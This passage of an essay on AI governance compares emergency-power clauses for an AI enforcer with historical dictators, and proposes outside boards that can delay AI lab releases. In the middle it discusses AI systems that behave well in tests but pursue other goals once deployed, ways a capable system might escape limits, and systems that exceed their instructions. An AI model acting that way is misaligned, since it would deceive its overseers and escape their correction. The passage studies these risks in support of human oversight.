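A president needs other people to carry out his orders, and their reluctance held back Ebert over Bavaria in 1923 and Yoon in 2024. Under Forethought's design, every police and military robot would follow the constitution as the AGI interprets it, so none could stall out of reluctance. That would have helped against General Seeckt, who could choose whom to obey, but it would remove the check that mattered most in South Korea. Law-following robots could replace that check only in part, because many who resisted on 3 December were citizens with no orders to refuse.

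A president can also be punished for misusing emergency powers. Rost considers the Roman dictator the closest historical model for a powerful agent that accepts limits, and cites Cincinnatus, who is said to have resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC. Rost attributes the office's success to three conditions: the dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, he belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and he would have suffered if he had refused. South Korea can imprison a former president and his ministers, and their successors will remember it. A court could order engineers to shut an AI system down or retrain it, but nobody knows whether that prospect would influence the system as prison influences a minister, though punishment could still deter the people who run it.

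The hardest difference is that people may be unable to understand the enforcer's reasoning. Rost distinguishes between reasoning that people cannot see, which better tools may fix, and reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. A declarer faced with the second kind would have to trust the enforcer or ignore it. The clause could require the enforcer to prove its case with things that people can check, such as a sample of a pathogen or a count of missing nuclear material. The enforcer would then be unable to act on dangers that only it could recognise, and this drawback would grow with its abilities. Without the requirement, though, the declarer would sign whatever it received.

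Some differences favour the AI. It need not have a party or want to win elections, and engineers could test it in thousands of simulated crises before giving it any authority, which nobody could have done with Hindenburg. But a system may behave well in tests and pursue other goals once it is in use, a risk Rost takes from the technical literature, so good results would be encouraging but not proof.

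Rost also considers three reasons why a very capable system might accept the clause at all. The system might want to respect limits, but this assumes that its designers have already managed to give it the right goals. It might be built so that it cannot escape, but nobody has shown how to do this for a system so capable. Or it might be too weak to escape, which contradicts the assumption that it is far more capable than people. Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that the system would accept correction because it concluded that human trust helps it govern well.

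The emergency clause is therefore most useful for an enforcer whose work people can still check. For a much more capable one, it would be more sensible to grant fewer powers from the start, or to divide enforcement among several systems that can restrain one another. Rost suggests dividing enforcement to avoid relying on a single system that might fail, but leaves the idea for further study.

### Laboratories that judge their own emergencies

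The companies that build advanced AI already face a version of this problem. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, criticises the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model, Claude. In the constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, including by Anthropic itself. But Anthropic also interprets and enforces the document, and could rewrite it at any time. The essay compares this arrangement with the rule of Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose tolerant policies depended on him because no institution existed to preserve them after his death.

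A laboratory that pauses training after an incident and resumes once it is satisfied with its own safeguards likewise declares, manages, ends and reviews the emergency by itself. But an emergency gave Brüning more power, whereas a pause delays a laboratory's work, loses it money and may help its competitors. A laboratory is therefore likely to recognise too few emergencies and end them too early. An outside body would need the right to start and prolong pauses. A right only to confirm or reject the laboratory's own pauses would be of little use.

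*The Enlightened Absolutists* proposes a modest first step, an external board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. The board could delay a model's release by 90 days for an independent review, by its own vote or after an employee petition. The company could not dismiss whoever enforces these rules or change the contract alone. The essay suggests that a company worried about losing to its rivals if it binds itself could promise to accept outside review once those rivals do.

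Such a board would have its own evidence and could act on it for 90 days. Outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory but cannot delay anything would have only the evidence. They could still embarrass the company if it ignored them, as France's Constitutional Council can embarrass a president who keeps his emergency powers too long.

A laboratory may also withhold a model because it does not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The same standard should apply to any system considered as an enforcer. The emergency clause depends on the enforcer using only its listed powers and giving them up on time, so a system that exceeds its instructions in tests should not have even the ordinary powers.
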